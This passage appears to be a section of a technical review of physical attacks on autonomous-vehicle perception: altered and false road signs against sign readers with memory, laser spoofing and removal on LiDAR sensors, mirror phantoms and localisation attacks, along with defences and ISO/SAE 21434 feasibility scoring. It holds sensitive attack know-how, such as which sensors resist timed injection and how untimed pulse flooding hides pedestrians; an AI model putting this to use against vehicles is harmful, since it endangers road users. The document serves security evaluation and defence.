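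Some attacks may also have failed because they were reproduced imperfectly. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), including two researchers from the four-car study, later tried to rebuild the attack from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*. They found that the earlier paper left out details they needed to compare the attack's effectiveness fairly. The attack's failure on all four cars is therefore weaker evidence against the original claim than it seems. The original test may also have used a more vulnerable car.

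### How sign memory changes the odds

Three of the four cars, C2 to C4, keep a recognised sign in memory until they pass it, which Wang and colleagues call spatial memorization. This helps in ordinary traffic, where a lorry may briefly block the view of a sign that still applies.

Suppose the camera has n chances to register a sign, and the attack succeeds on each with probability p, independently of the others. A hiding attack has to succeed every time, so its chance of success over the whole approach is

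pⁿ.

An appearing attack fails only if it fails every time, so its chance of success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With ten chances per approach and a 90% success rate at each chance, a hiding attack works on 35% of approaches, while an appearing attack almost never fails. At a 50% success rate, the hiding attack works on about one approach in a thousand, and the appearing attack fails on about one in a thousand. To work on nine approaches out of ten, a hiding attack needs a success rate of about 99% at each chance, while an appearing attack needs about 21%.

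This can reverse the ranking of published attacks. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* judged appearing attacks harder than hiding attacks, because the pattern has to imitate a particular sign's features rather than just remove them. Its single-frame figures are consistent with that judgment. The last column below applies the two formulas to those figures, treating each figure as the success rate at each of ten independent chances.

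| Test | Attack | Success per frame | Success over ten chances, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filmed from a car at 20 to 30 km/h | Hiding | 96.5% | 70% |
| Filmed from a car at 20 to 30 km/h | Appearing | 60.5% | More than 99.9% |
| Transfer to the detector RetinaNet | Hiding | 71.0% | 3% |
| Transfer to the detector RetinaNet | Appearing | 11.9% | 72% |

An attack that seems nearly ineffective when judged frame by frame could therefore be the more dangerous one for a car that remembers signs. Wang and colleagues developed a separate set of system-level measures for each kind of attack and rescored published attacks with them.

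It is doubtful that the chances are independent, because successive frames show the model the same pattern in the same light. In the extreme case, where every chance within an approach has the same outcome, both attacks succeed on a share p of approaches and memory makes no difference. Real results should normally fall between this extreme and the values given by the two formulas.

The four-car results also suggest that the car's chances to detect the sign were not independent. If the stickers had hidden the sign from C2 with a probability of 0.9 at each of ten independent chances, each run would have had a 35% chance of success, and six successes in six runs would have had a probability of one in 550. Either the stickers worked far more than 90% of the time on this car, or success at one chance made success at the next much more likely. Morgulis and colleagues saw similar consistency in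 2019, when the same signs fooled the car lap after lap.

Success also varies with distance, which an average across distances can obscure. If stickers hide a sign 95% of the time from far away but only 10% of the time at close range, they can keep it hidden throughout at most 10% of approaches. For an appearing attack, the distance at which it works best matters most, provided that the car still has time to react.

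A manufacturer could adjust the memory to resist false signs, but that would make real signs easier to hide. Suppose the car stored a sign only after detecting it at three of the ten chances, instead of one. An appearing attack that works 10% of the time at each chance would then succeed on 7% of approaches, down from 65%. A hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each chance would succeed on 93%, up from 35%. The right setting depends on which mistake is more dangerous for each sign. Missing a stop sign can put a car in the path of crossing traffic, while braking for a false one on a fast road can cause a rear-end collision.

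### Where memory fails as an explanation

Wang and colleagues suggest that sign memory is a major reason published attacks did so badly on commercial systems, but their results only partly support this.

In this small sample of four cars, C1 was the only one without sign memory, and it resisted every attack. If memory had been the main obstacle, C1 should have been the easiest to fool. Something else must have protected it, perhaps a model that reacted differently to the patterns. C2, the only car that any attack fooled, does have memory, so the successful stickers must have kept the sign hidden for the whole approach.

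Memory may still have protected C3 and C4. Their detectors could have missed the altered signs in many frames and recognised them in a few, which would have been enough to put the signs on the display. The display would look the same if the stickers had never affected the detectors. A manufacturer could tell which happened by checking the detector's output frame by frame. This matters for later versions of the software, because changing the memory would make the car vulnerable if memory was compensating for a weak detector, while the risk would come from replacing or retraining the detector if it resisted the stickers itself.

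Poor transfer could explain the failures on all three resistant cars. In digital tests described by Ma and colleagues, an older appearing attack fooled the detector used in its design in 98.6% of images, but its success against seven others ranged from 0.5% to 20.4%. A hiding attack that depended as closely on its substitute model would fail on most cars, with or without memory. The tests involved a different kind of attack, so they show only that this explanation is plausible.

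Map data is a less likely explanation. A car could display a sign stored in its map without recognising it through the camera. Wang and colleagues think this is unlikely to account for their results, and a map would not normally include a temporary sign on the roof of a car park.

Separating these explanations would require testing more cars without memory, or a car whose memory engineers could switch off. The sample has only one car without memory, so differences between manufacturers' models could mask even a large effect of memory.

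### False signs on production cars

If sign memory works as the arithmetic suggests, appearing attacks should do much better on production cars than hiding attacks. Two studies have tested appearing attacks on these cars. *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models* (2023) tested printed images from a text-to-image model on a Tesla Model 3, which detected 73% of them as stop signs.

It isn't clear how many of these detections were mistakes that a person would also have made. Ma and colleagues later showed volunteers images made by the same method and asked whether they contained a real stop sign. When the image kept the word "STOP", 68% said yes, and when it did not, 26% did. An image that most people also take for a stop sign is more like an ordinary counterfeit than an attack on weaknesses specific to a model.

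Ma and colleagues then developed their own images, which resemble advertisements or street art, and tested them on the sign readers of two production cars from different leading brands. Each test used a false 5 km/h speed limit or a false "children crossing" sign, placed in front of the car or to one side. Each car drove past each arrangement ten times while an experimenter in the back seat watched the display. The cars displayed the false sign on 97% of passes.

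The researchers moved the car away and cleared its memory after each pass. Otherwise, a car might have kept displaying a false sign from an earlier pass, and one success would have been counted several times. In a test of hiding attacks, leftover memory would instead make later runs fail. Any repeated test on a car that remembers signs needs the same precaution.

Sorted by what the attacker wanted, the results from production cars look less contradictory:

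| Attacker's goal | Study | Cars tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a real sign | Wang and colleagues | Four | 2 of 30 combinations worked |
| Hide or misread a real sign | *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* | One | Both attacks worked, with no success rate given |
| Misread a real sign | Morgulis and colleagues | One | About 40% of selected signs worked |
| Misread a real sign | McAfee | Two 2016 cars and one from 2020 | Worked repeatedly on the older cars and not on the newer one |
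| Create a false sign | *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models* | One | 73% of printed images worked |
| Create a false sign | Ma and colleagues | Two | 97% of passes |

The low result for hiding and the high results for false signs fit the prediction, but we can't attribute the whole difference to memory, because Ma and colleagues used different cars, different signs and a newer method that transfers unusually well. In digital tests on eight research detectors, their images succeeded 82.7% of the time on average, compared with 17.0% for the older appearing attack, which had overfitted to its own model. A fair comparison would use the same method to make a hiding attack and an appearing attack, and test both on the same cars.

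The 97% also comes from only two commercial systems and two types of sign, tested on a sunny afternoon. At night, Ma and colleagues tested their false stop sign only on a research detector, which recognised it in 47.8% of frames. They expect this rate to be enough to fool a car that remembers signs it has detected, and the formula for appearing attacks gives the same result, but nobody has confirmed it on a car.

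This study also did not show that either car would brake. The effect of a false sign on the dashboard depends on whether the car uses it to control its speed or only to inform the driver. In ten simulated runs, a driving system stopped unnecessarily every time for the new images and never for three sets of older ones. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to distance, because the simulated car recognised the older images only when it was too close to respond.

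An attacker who wanted to create a false sign could copy a real one, and most cars would presumably recognise it. A computed image is more useful than a copy only if people would notice the copy. Only 21% of volunteers thought the computed images contained a real stop sign, compared with 90% for genuine signs, so most drivers might not realise why the car had reacted. But only 41% thought the images were likely to appear in daily life, so many people might still find them odd.

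Not all newer methods have been tested on production cars. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2026) altered signs with infrared light, which people can't see but many car cameras detect. They report success rates of up to 100% on research models, including tests from a vehicle moving at up to 30 kilometres per hour. Their attacker does not know the model's internals but can see the probability it assigns to each possible answer.

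Zimmer and colleagues suggest that car owners could test altered signs by watching their own dashboards. This would confirm whether a finished attack works, but a dashboard shows only the car's final classification, which gives an attacker much less information than a set of probabilities would. The researchers informed Mercedes, Mobileye and Tesla of their findings. Those companies can test the attack directly against their own models and memory settings, which outsiders can observe only through the display.

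## Laser spoofing of LiDAR sensors

A laser attack on LiDAR interferes with the sensor's measurements by shining light directly into it, whereas an altered road sign changes the scene in front of a camera. Outsiders can study LiDAR sensors more easily than a carmaker's sign-recognition system, because many LiDAR models are sold openly and report every point they measure.

An attacker using a laser faces obstacles that an attacker using a sticker does not. The sensor is small, may be moving fast, and may fire its laser at times an outsider can't predict. It is disputed whether these obstacles rule the attacks out or only delay them until someone builds better equipment.

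### Distance from the timing of an echo

The most common kind of LiDAR fires a short laser pulse and times its reflection, as Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) explain in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*. If the reflection arrives after a time t, the object's distance is

d = ct/2,

where c is the speed of light. The formula divides by two because the light travels out and back. A reflection that takes 200 billionths of a second comes from an object 30 metres away. The sensor repeats this measurement in thousands of directions to build a cloud of points, and a detector then looks for groups of points shaped like cars or people.

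A basic LiDAR sensor can't distinguish the reflection of its own pulse from another pulse that arrives while it is waiting. A false pulse can therefore move a point nearer or farther, but only along the line the sensor is measuring. An injection attack moves points to form an object that isn't there. A removal attack moves a real object's points elsewhere, or to a distance at which the sensor discards them, until the detector no longer recognises the object.

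Injecting false points requires more precise timing than removing real ones. To put a false point at a chosen distance, the attacker's pulse has to arrive at the right moment after the sensor's own. An error of one billionth of a second moves the point by 15 centimetres, and an error of one millionth moves it by 150 metres. The attacker must therefore predict when the sensor will fire, which requires detailed knowledge of its scanning pattern. Sato and colleagues call this a white-box attack on the sensor. To remove real points, the attacker only has to displace them. Flooding the sensor with pulses scatters the points at random, and the attacker doesn't need to know when the sensor fires.

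### Early work on one sensor, 2015 to 2023

According to Sato and colleagues, Petit and colleagues published the first LiDAR spoofing attack in 2015. They sent the sensor's own pulses back to it and created at least 200 false points. The false objects could appear only in the direction of the attacker's device and no closer than it, so the device would have been the nearer obstacle. In 2017 Shin and colleagues overcame this by predicting the sensor's timing, but they could create only about ten points. They also made a metal plate about 40 centimetres across disappear from the sensor's data for less than four seconds.

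*Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) examined whether false points could make a car react. In an indoor laboratory, the researchers attacked a Velodyne VLP-16 sensor and could create about 100 points, roughly 60 of them stable, in a strip eight degrees wide. They then added such points to recordings from real roads and ran the modified recordings through the detector in Baidu's Apollo. The detector did not register any of the simple shapes they tried as an obstacle.

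"Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving" reports that spoofing succeeded only when the pattern of false points was computed to exploit weaknesses in the detector, and it assumes the attacker knows the detector completely. A standard optimisation method created a false obstacle close to the car in 30% of cases, and an improved method did so in about 75%. In Apollo's simulator, selected patterns made a moving car brake hard and kept a waiting car stationary at a junction. Only the spoofing of points was tested physically.

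Later studies raised the number of points to 200 and assumed that an attacker could arrange them in any shape. This became the standard threat model for injection, although nobody had measured how accurately an attacker could place the points. Nearly all the physical evidence came from the VLP-16. The 2019 study argued that its attack could extend to a more advanced Velodyne sensor because the two sensors had similar designs. In 2023 Cao and colleagues used precise timing to remove about 4,000 points from a VLP-16's view.

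### Nine sensors compared

Sato and colleagues obtained nine commercial sensors, three first-generation and six newer. With a better-built device, they could place more than 6,000 false points on the VLP-16, spread over more than 80 degrees. Imitating a nearby car takes about 2,000 points over 15 degrees, so an attacker could copy the car's whole shape without exploiting a weakness in the detector. The points were accurate to about 10 centimetres within one sensor sweep, and the whole pattern shifted by about 35 centimetres between sweeps.

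This precise control did not work on any other sensor. The VLP-32c, from the same manufacturer and generation, fires two lasers at once, so every false point appeared with a second one at the same distance. Five of the six newer sensors vary the moment of each pulse at random (timing randomisation). The sixth, the XT32, uses pulse fingerprinting, in which it sends pulses in pairs and accepts a reflection only if the gap between the two is the expected one. Manufacturers added both features mainly to stop neighbouring LiDARs from interfering with one another.

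Random timing spreads an injected object along the line of sight. The typical displacement ranged from 1.5 metres on one sensor to 110 metres on another. In digital tests based on these measurements, five detectors trained on the same data reported a false car in 80% to 100% of cases without random timing, and in 16% to 34% on average with it. The success criterion favoured the attacker, since it counted any detected object that overlapped the intended position.

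The protection also depended on the detector's training data. Random timing reduced the average success rate to 10% against a detector trained on Apollo's data, but the same design trained on nuScenes, a public collection of driving data, was fooled every time. The nuScenes version would report a car from as few as ten points, so even badly scattered points were enough. This also made it hard to hide a real car from it, because a removal attack had to erase almost all the points. The Apollo version was harder to fool with fake points but easier to attack by removing real ones. Tuning a detector against one of these attacks may therefore make the other easier.

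Timed removal failed on all the newer sensors for the same reason injection did. Sato and colleagues then tried flooding the sensor with pulses, which an attacker can do without knowing the sensor's timing. The table shows the share of points each method removed within the arc it affected, for the seven sensors with published results.

| Sensor | Feature that affects the attack | Timed removal | Untimed removal |
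|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | None | 96.9% | 78.1% |
| VLP-32c | Two lasers fire at once | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| Horizon | Random timing | Not possible | 79.9% |
| L515 | Random timing | Not possible | 91.3% |
| Helios | Random timing | Not possible | 24.8% |
| OS1-32 | Random timing | Not possible | 43.8%, in an arc of less than one degree |
| XT32 | Fingerprinting | Not possible | 2.1% |

The figure for Helios is low mainly because its field of view is unusually tall, and its losses near the centre were similar to those of the other sensors. The OS1-32 lost only 28 points because the researchers had no laser suited to it, so that result is weak evidence about its defences. Only the XT32 clearly resisted the attack through its own design.

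The researchers used the measured losses in a simulation to test whether a car would crash. A car running Apollo approached a stationary vehicle at 40 km/h, with ten runs for each starting distance of the attack. The car with the VLP-16 always stopped in time when the attack began 10 metres away, and always crashed when it began at 18 metres or more. The results with the Helios were almost the same, even though it had lost a much smaller share of its points overall. The car with the XT32 did not crash at any of the seven distances, although the attack had hidden the vehicle from individual detectors in up to 32% of cases. Sato and colleagues think the tracker compensated for these missed detections.

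After these results, fingerprinting still appeared to prevent removal attacks, and nobody had shown that an attacker could keep a laser aimed at the sensor of a fast-moving car.

### Removal at 60 kilometres per hour

In 2025 much of the same team addressed both obstacles in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues). Among the earlier physical tests they list, the longest range was 15 metres and the fastest target moved at 5 km/h. Their system finds a vehicle's LiDAR and follows it automatically from about 110 metres away. They also developed a way to remove objects from the output of fingerprinted sensors, which requires the attacker to know roughly when the sensor scans the object.

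In the high-speed trials, a person drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof along a private road towards a pedestrian standing two metres from the lane, while the researchers used a roadside attack device to try to hide the pedestrian from the LiDAR. They made four runs at each of six speeds and scored each run from 70 metres before the pedestrian, when the car had reached its intended speed.

The tests covered the Horizon, which has random timing, and the AT128, which has fingerprinting. The table compares the attack's success rate at 60 km/h with how often each detector missed the pedestrian when there was no attack.

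| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon: missed without attack | Horizon: attack success | AT128: missed without attack | AT128: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

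In the Horizon test, the detector always found the pedestrian between 10 and 40 metres without an attack, but rarely did under attack. A car at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake, not counting reaction time, so a car that relied on this sensor would have had almost no margin left when the attack weakened. Speed made no obvious difference, which suggests that aiming was no longer the main obstacle.

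The AT128 result is much less clear at close range. Between 20 and 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian about as often without the attack as with it. Within 10 metres, the attack's reported success rate was lower than the ordinary miss rate. The attack clearly worked beyond 40 metres, but the close-range figures are not evidence that it would have prevented a car from braking. Sato and colleagues attribute the decline at close range to their device, which sometimes failed to pick up the sensor's light. They expect better engineering to solve this, but did not test a solution.

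Stationary tests give better evidence that fingerprinting can fail. Indoors, the new method removed all the points in the target area from the AT128 and 96% from the XT32, while the older method never removed more than 20% from either. Outdoors, the new method hid a parked car 12 metres from the XT32 in 98% of frames over 15 seconds. The XT32 had prevented every simulated crash in the earlier study. Even the older method worked against a third fingerprinted sensor, the Mid-360.

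All the high-speed percentages are based on little data. At 60 km/h, a car covers ten metres in 0.6 seconds. If the LiDAR completes a typical 10 to 20 sweeps per second, four runs give 24 to 48 sweeps for each row of the table. One extra detection could therefore change a result by two to four percentage points.

The attack's long range may matter more than its exact success rates. If a pedestrian is hidden from 70 metres onwards, the tracker has no earlier detections to retain, unlike with the altered stop signs in Wang and colleagues' first simulations. Apollo's tracker, as configured in that study, needed four detections in a row to start a track, which would be rare if the attack hid the pedestrian in 96% of sweeps. But the 2025 road trials measured only the detector's output, so this remains a prediction.

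The same team also tested an injection attack on a car moving at 60 km/h, trying to create a false wall across the road. The car's LiDAR was a VLP-32c, whose fixed scanning pattern an attacker can predict. The attack produced an average of about 1,000 false points when the car was 20 to 30 metres from the intended wall, but only about 250 at 50 to 60 metres. The trial shows that an attacker can inject points into a fast-moving car's sensor data, but a human was driving, so it does not show how a self-driving car would respond.

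### The trial with software in control

A separate trial, at much lower speeds, tested how a self-driving vehicle responded. The vehicle was a small development model with a VLP-32c LiDAR and the Autoware driving system. Its LiDAR software grouped neighbouring points into objects without using a neural network. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable mock car. Under the removal attack, it drove into the mock car at no more than 5 km/h. In the injection trial, it was travelling at up to 15 km/h when it stopped for a false wall, and it remained stopped for as long as the attack lasted.

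This was the first attack on the LiDAR of a vehicle controlled by such software, and it demonstrated every step from laser to collision. The test used one vehicle with an older sensor, so it doesn't give a rate that evaluators could apply to other cars. No trial has combined road speed, a newer sensor and software control. Sato and colleagues think a crash at higher speed is very likely feasible, and say that their test site prevented them from trying it.

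The attacks worked under several conditions:

- The road was straight and flat.
- The attacker knew the height of the sensor in advance.
- Removal on the stronger fingerprinted sensors required partial knowledge of their scanning.
- Injection required a sensor with a predictable scanning pattern.
- The device followed a single LiDAR, and the software relied on that sensor to detect obstacles.

The first two conditions would not protect many vehicles, since most fast driving is on fairly straight, level roads and anyone can look up or estimate a sensor's position. The last is more restrictive because, according to Zhang and colleagues, removing an object from the LiDAR data leads to a collision only if LiDAR dominates the combined sensor data and the error persists while the object is close. Sato and colleagues consider sensor fusion helpful but far from sufficient, though they did not test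 their attack against it.

The researchers also did not test the proprietary sensors that robotaxi companies such as Waymo use, and they acknowledge that those may have their own safeguards. Before publishing, they informed companies that make highly automated vehicles with LiDAR. Critics ask why anyone would use a costly laser instead of throwing a rock. The researchers reply that spoofing attacks the technology itself, so it may appeal to someone who wants to discredit autonomous driving.

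### Attacks on a vehicle's estimate of its position

Many vehicles also use LiDAR to locate themselves by comparing the latest points with a map or earlier sweeps. An error of 0.29 metres on a local road, or 0.74 metres on a motorway, is enough to put a car's wheels on the lane line. *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) tested whether spoofing could cause errors this large.

The attacker knows the vehicle's route and can identify its LiDAR, but doesn't know which positioning software the vehicle runs. The target is something like an autonomous bus on a fixed route that uses neither satellite positioning nor inertial sensors, which measure the vehicle's own movement. The physical test used a ground robot with a VLP-32c LiDAR, limited to a range of 50 metres. Removal caused average position errors of 4.2 to 8.4 metres across three positioning programs, and injection caused errors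 of 2.8 to 4.8 metres. These figures are errors in the software's estimate of the robot's position, not distances that the robot strayed from its path.

In simulation, injection had done more damage than removal, the reverse of the field result. The simulated injection had been too strong, because in the field the device could inject points into only 8 to 10 of the sensor's 32 layers. Simulated removal from random places along the route caused an average error of 1.1 metres, compared with 14.1 metres from a place chosen for its vulnerability, so an evaluator who tested only random places would have found little danger.

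Those attacks worked mainly in open areas with few distinctive features. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide et al., 2026) introduced an injection method for built-up and indoor settings, and also included two positioning programs that combine LiDAR with inertial sensors. In simulation, the new method caused an error of at least three metres in 87.2% of trials, compared with 22.8% for a fixed false wall.

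The physical test took place indoors with a VLP-16 and an inertial sensor. The reported success rate, close to 100% for all three programs, comes from processing each recording 100 times with different random starting values. This is good evidence that the software fails reliably on those recordings, but the 100 runs were not separate attacks. Nagata and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a known scanning pattern and may do poorly against newer sensors. Three years after the nine-sensor comparison, precise injection still depended on the same kind of older LiDAR.

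### Phantom obstacles made with mirrors

Random pulse timing and fingerprints can help a LiDAR sensor reject light from another device, but they don't help against a mirror, which reflects the sensor's own pulses. A pulse that bounces off a mirror, hits an object and returns by the same path has the right timing and fingerprint. The sensor calculates the object's position as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line, so it places the object behind the mirror. If the mirror sends the pulse away instead, the sensor can fail to detect a real object.

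In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used mirrors to create false LiDAR points in a closed car park, testing a car that had a newer Ouster LiDAR and ran Autoware. Larger mirrors produced denser false points. With the two larger arrangements, Autoware reported a vehicle with 65% and 74% confidence. While driving itself at 8 km/h, the car stopped for phantom obstacles either well before a turn or abruptly in the middle of it, depending on the angle of the mirrors.

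The evidence for removing objects is narrower. A mirror placed between a stationary car and a traffic cone four metres ahead removed the cone from the LiDAR points, and Autoware's map showed free space. The test didn't include a self-driving car approaching the cone. Someone who can place a mirror in front of a cone could also take the cone away, so this attack offers little advantage unless the attacker wants human drivers to see the cone.

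Yahia and colleagues also reported collisions, but only in simulation. In all three arrangements tested, a car braked hard for a phantom and was hit by the car behind, partly because the simple program controlling the following car reacted too late. The car-park trials are firm evidence that a phantom can stop a car moving at walking pace, and the simulation shows one way this could become dangerous at higher speeds.

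### Defences and their costs

In the nine-sensor study, Sato and colleagues recommended random timing as the most cost-effective protection. It creates no risk to people's eyes, adds little delay and does not shorten the sensor's range. They rated it highly against both injection and removal. The evidence supports that rating for injection with most detectors, but their own simulation does not support it for removal, because the car with Helios crashed as reliably as the unprotected car once the attack began 17 metres away.

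Stronger fingerprints are more expensive. Eye-safety rules limit how much laser power a sensor may emit in a given time, so a sensor that sends N pulses for each measurement has to give each one 1/N of the power. Its range then falls to roughly

1/√N

of the original. A sensor that could measure 200 metres with one pulse would reach about 141 metres with two and 100 metres with four. A manufacturer would have to give up the ability to see distant objects on every journey to gain protection against an attack that may never happen.

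*A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a two-part fingerprint that needs no extra pulses. The prototype is designed to vary both the gap between the two pulses and their relative brightness. For example, if a flood of false pulses matched the gap half the time and the brightness one time in five, and the two were independent, it would match both only 10% of the time.

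In an indoor test with a pedestrian 40 metres away, the attack ruined every measurement without this defence, while 73% survived with it. That would probably be enough to detect the pedestrian, since the 2025 road trials suggested that an attacker has to remove about 95% of the points to hide someone completely. However, Nonaka and colleagues applied the brightness check afterwards to recorded data from two separate scans. They also tested only the untimed attack from 2023, not the newer one they cite as the reason that timing alone is inadequate. As with the image defences that failed against adaptive attackers, the result shows only how the defence performs against an attacker who hasn't adapted to it. They add that attacks which return the sensor's own pulses would need a different defence.

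Another approach tries to recover the real points after an attack. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2026) uses the complete record of light reaching the sensor, which often still contains the real reflection, though it is weaker than the false ones. Many LiDARs measure with several receivers at once. The attacker's wide beam reaches all of them in the same pattern, whereas real reflections differ between receivers, and a neural network learns to separate the two.

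The team trained the network entirely on simulated attacks and tested it on a production-ready sensor developed with a major supplier. The network recovered 92% of hidden vehicles in stationary scenes and 73% while driving. Its main drawback is that it needs data that sensors normally discard to save storage, bandwidth and time. A carmaker can't add this defence to an existing car unless the car's sensor can supply that data.

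Vehicles can also check LiDAR against sensors the laser can't reach. Nagata and colleagues compared the LiDAR position with one calculated from inertial sensors, and used the inertial position when the two disagreed. In simulation, 96% of the alarms were correct and the method detected 97% of the spoofing errors. The method needs tuning on a known route, and it can only cover a limited interruption because inertial estimates drift. Yahia and colleagues tried a thermal camera against mirror attacks. It showed no warm object where the phantom stood, and the mirror appeared as a cool patch. Hot weather reduces that contrast, and small or distant mirrors are hard to detect.

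The simplest defence is to detect the attack. Flooding leaves a distinctive random scatter of points, and Sato and colleagues recommend that a car detect this and slow down. The car may then avoid hitting an unseen pedestrian, but an attacker can still slow traffic to a crawl. Because the defence turns a removal attack into a disruption, it helps against an attacker who wants a crash but does little against one who wants to embarrass the operator.

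### Which obstacles last

The early threat model for injection assumed that an attacker could draw any shape on any LiDAR, which later proved possible on only one of the sensors tested. It also underestimated the attacker by assuming a limit of about 200 points. Three software defences relied on this kind of limit when they checked for false objects that were too sparse or physically implausible. That limit no longer held on the VLP-16 once Sato and colleagues could inject a complete car, and on newer sensors the defences addressed an attack that nobody could carry out.

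It was also premature to conclude that newer features would stop spoofing. Random timing stopped timed removal, but a method that needed no timing replaced it. Fingerprinting prevented every simulated crash in one study but failed in stationary tests two years later. Defenders have also misjudged their own options. In 2023, Sato and colleagues saw no value in using sensors that take several measurements at once to defend against removal, but the 2026 reconstruction method relies on this feature.

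The obstacles that attackers overcame quickly were mostly engineering problems, such as aiming at a moving car, reaching it from a distance and producing enough false points. Random timing has held up better against precise injection because the attack depends on knowing the timing, which even a better device can't predict. It did not stop removal attacks, which don't depend on that knowledge. Fingerprinting also makes the attacker guess, but there are so few possibilities that a flood of pulses can match one by chance. When a threat model excludes an attack, evaluators should therefore ask whether the attacker lacks information they can't predict or only better equipment. If the attacker lacks only equipment, evaluators should set an early date to review the exclusion.

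Independent teams should also repeat the central results. Kentaro Yoshioka of Keio University co-wrote both of the Sato studies, both localisation studies and both of the 2026 sensor defences. The shared expertise helps explain the fast progress, but it also means that most of the recent evidence on what these attacks can do comes from one laboratory's equipment and methods. The most useful next trial would test a current sensor, a camera and complete driving software together on a closed road at normal speed, run by a team that had no part in designing the attack.

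## What an attacker must know, reach and spend

Keeping a laser on the sensor of a fast-moving car was an unsolved problem in 2023 but had been solved by 2025. Researchers disagree about whether attackers will overcome their other obstacles as quickly. Those who have tried to repeat published attacks stress how much skill and time it took. Others reply that most of the work only has to be done once, and that less skilled people can then copy the result.

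An attacker has to prepare the attack, for example by computing and printing a pattern, and learn enough about the target for it to work. They also have to reach the right place, stay unnoticed for long enough, and repeat the attack if they want more than one success. These are five separate requirements, so "knowledge, access and cost" is too coarse a description to judge whether a threat model is realistic.

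Preparation and learning are largely one-off costs, while the attacker has to reach the place and avoid notice every time. If F is the one-off cost, v is the cost of each use and n is the number of uses, the average cost per use is

F/n + v.

Equipment that costs $10,000 adds $10,000 to the cost of an attack if the attacker uses it once, but $100 per attack if they use it a hundred times. Someone who copies a finished attack avoids most of the fixed cost F but still pays the full per-attack cost v.

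### Rebuilding a published patch

The best evidence on preparation comes from *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2023), in which Hamon and Junklewitz of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre rebuilt GRAPHITE, a published method for making patches that fool traffic-sign classifiers. They had expertise in both AI and security and used the original study's model and data, but they still had to work out settings missing from the GRAPHITE paper and repair faults in the published code.

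Averaged over many pairs of real and intended signs, the patches in their version worked under 75% of the simulated viewing conditions, close to the published 78%. When they simulated a different set of conditions, the figure fell to 55%. In another digital test, the success rate started at 70%. Changing only the perspective reduced it to 23%, and changing perspective, colour, brightness and patch position together reduced it to between 7% and 18%. They also stuck paper patches on a real stop sign in a laboratory. Lighting made little difference, but a small adjustment of the camera could determine whether a patch worked.

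Hamon and Junklewitz conclude that such attacks would take significant resources and knowledge on real roads, and that this should lower the threat rating. Their experience is good evidence of how hard one method was for one small team with limited time. But much of the difficulty came from poor documentation, and they have since published their own code. They also note that ready-made attack libraries make attacks more accessible to people who don't specialise in machine learning. The patches' sensitivity to viewing angle is a more durable obstacle, since better documentation wouldn't remove it.

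An attack can require little computing power. Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, measured the effort of corrupting a road-sign classifier through its training data. The attack took 21 steps and about 17 minutes on a desktop computer, including training, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 6%. However, the experiment allowed the attacker to alter half of the training images, and an outsider would struggle to get that access. Schröder and Breier found no sound way to combine steps, time and computing power into one measure of effort, so they report them separately.

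### The rating in ISO/SAE 21434

Under ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity engineering standard for road vehicles, carmakers rate how feasible each attack is and how much harm it would do, then combine the two into a single risk value from 1 to 5. A UN regulation requires a risk assessment of the whole vehicle before a model can get type approval, the official permission to sell it.

The standard leaves the choice of feasibility method to the manufacturer, but it gives three examples, which Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, compare. The most detailed one adds up points for five factors:

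| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, made to order 7, several made to order 9 |

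A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The scoring steps are uneven, so an attack that takes five weeks instead of four scores 13 points more, which can move it from high to very low feasibility.

The two simpler methods base their ratings largely or entirely on how the attacker reaches the target. Both give a very low rating to any attack that requires physical access to a component, however weak the component is. They fit an altered road sign poorly because the attacker touches the sign but never the car. Under the simplest method, an analyst must rate this attack very low if they classify the access as "physical", but medium if they classify it as "adjacent".

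Breier and Hou show how much a points total depends on who attacks and when, even when the hardware is equally weak. One of their examples uses an electromagnetic pulse to disrupt a car computer while it checks its own software. The first person to develop the attack scores 27 points (very low feasibility). A follower with the published procedure and a computer of their own scores 11 (high). The follower scores 15 (medium) in a workshop with authorised access, and 21 (low) as a stranger who would have to remove the computer and put it back unnoticed.

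Smart card certifiers rate the discovery of an attack separately from its repetition, but ISO/SAE 21434 does not. Breier and Hou recommend rating repetition by default, because cars can stay in service for well over a decade and attack procedures spread in that time. Their rule suits attacks on a component that is identical in every car, but it suits printed patches less well because a copied patch may fail on a different manufacturer's detector.

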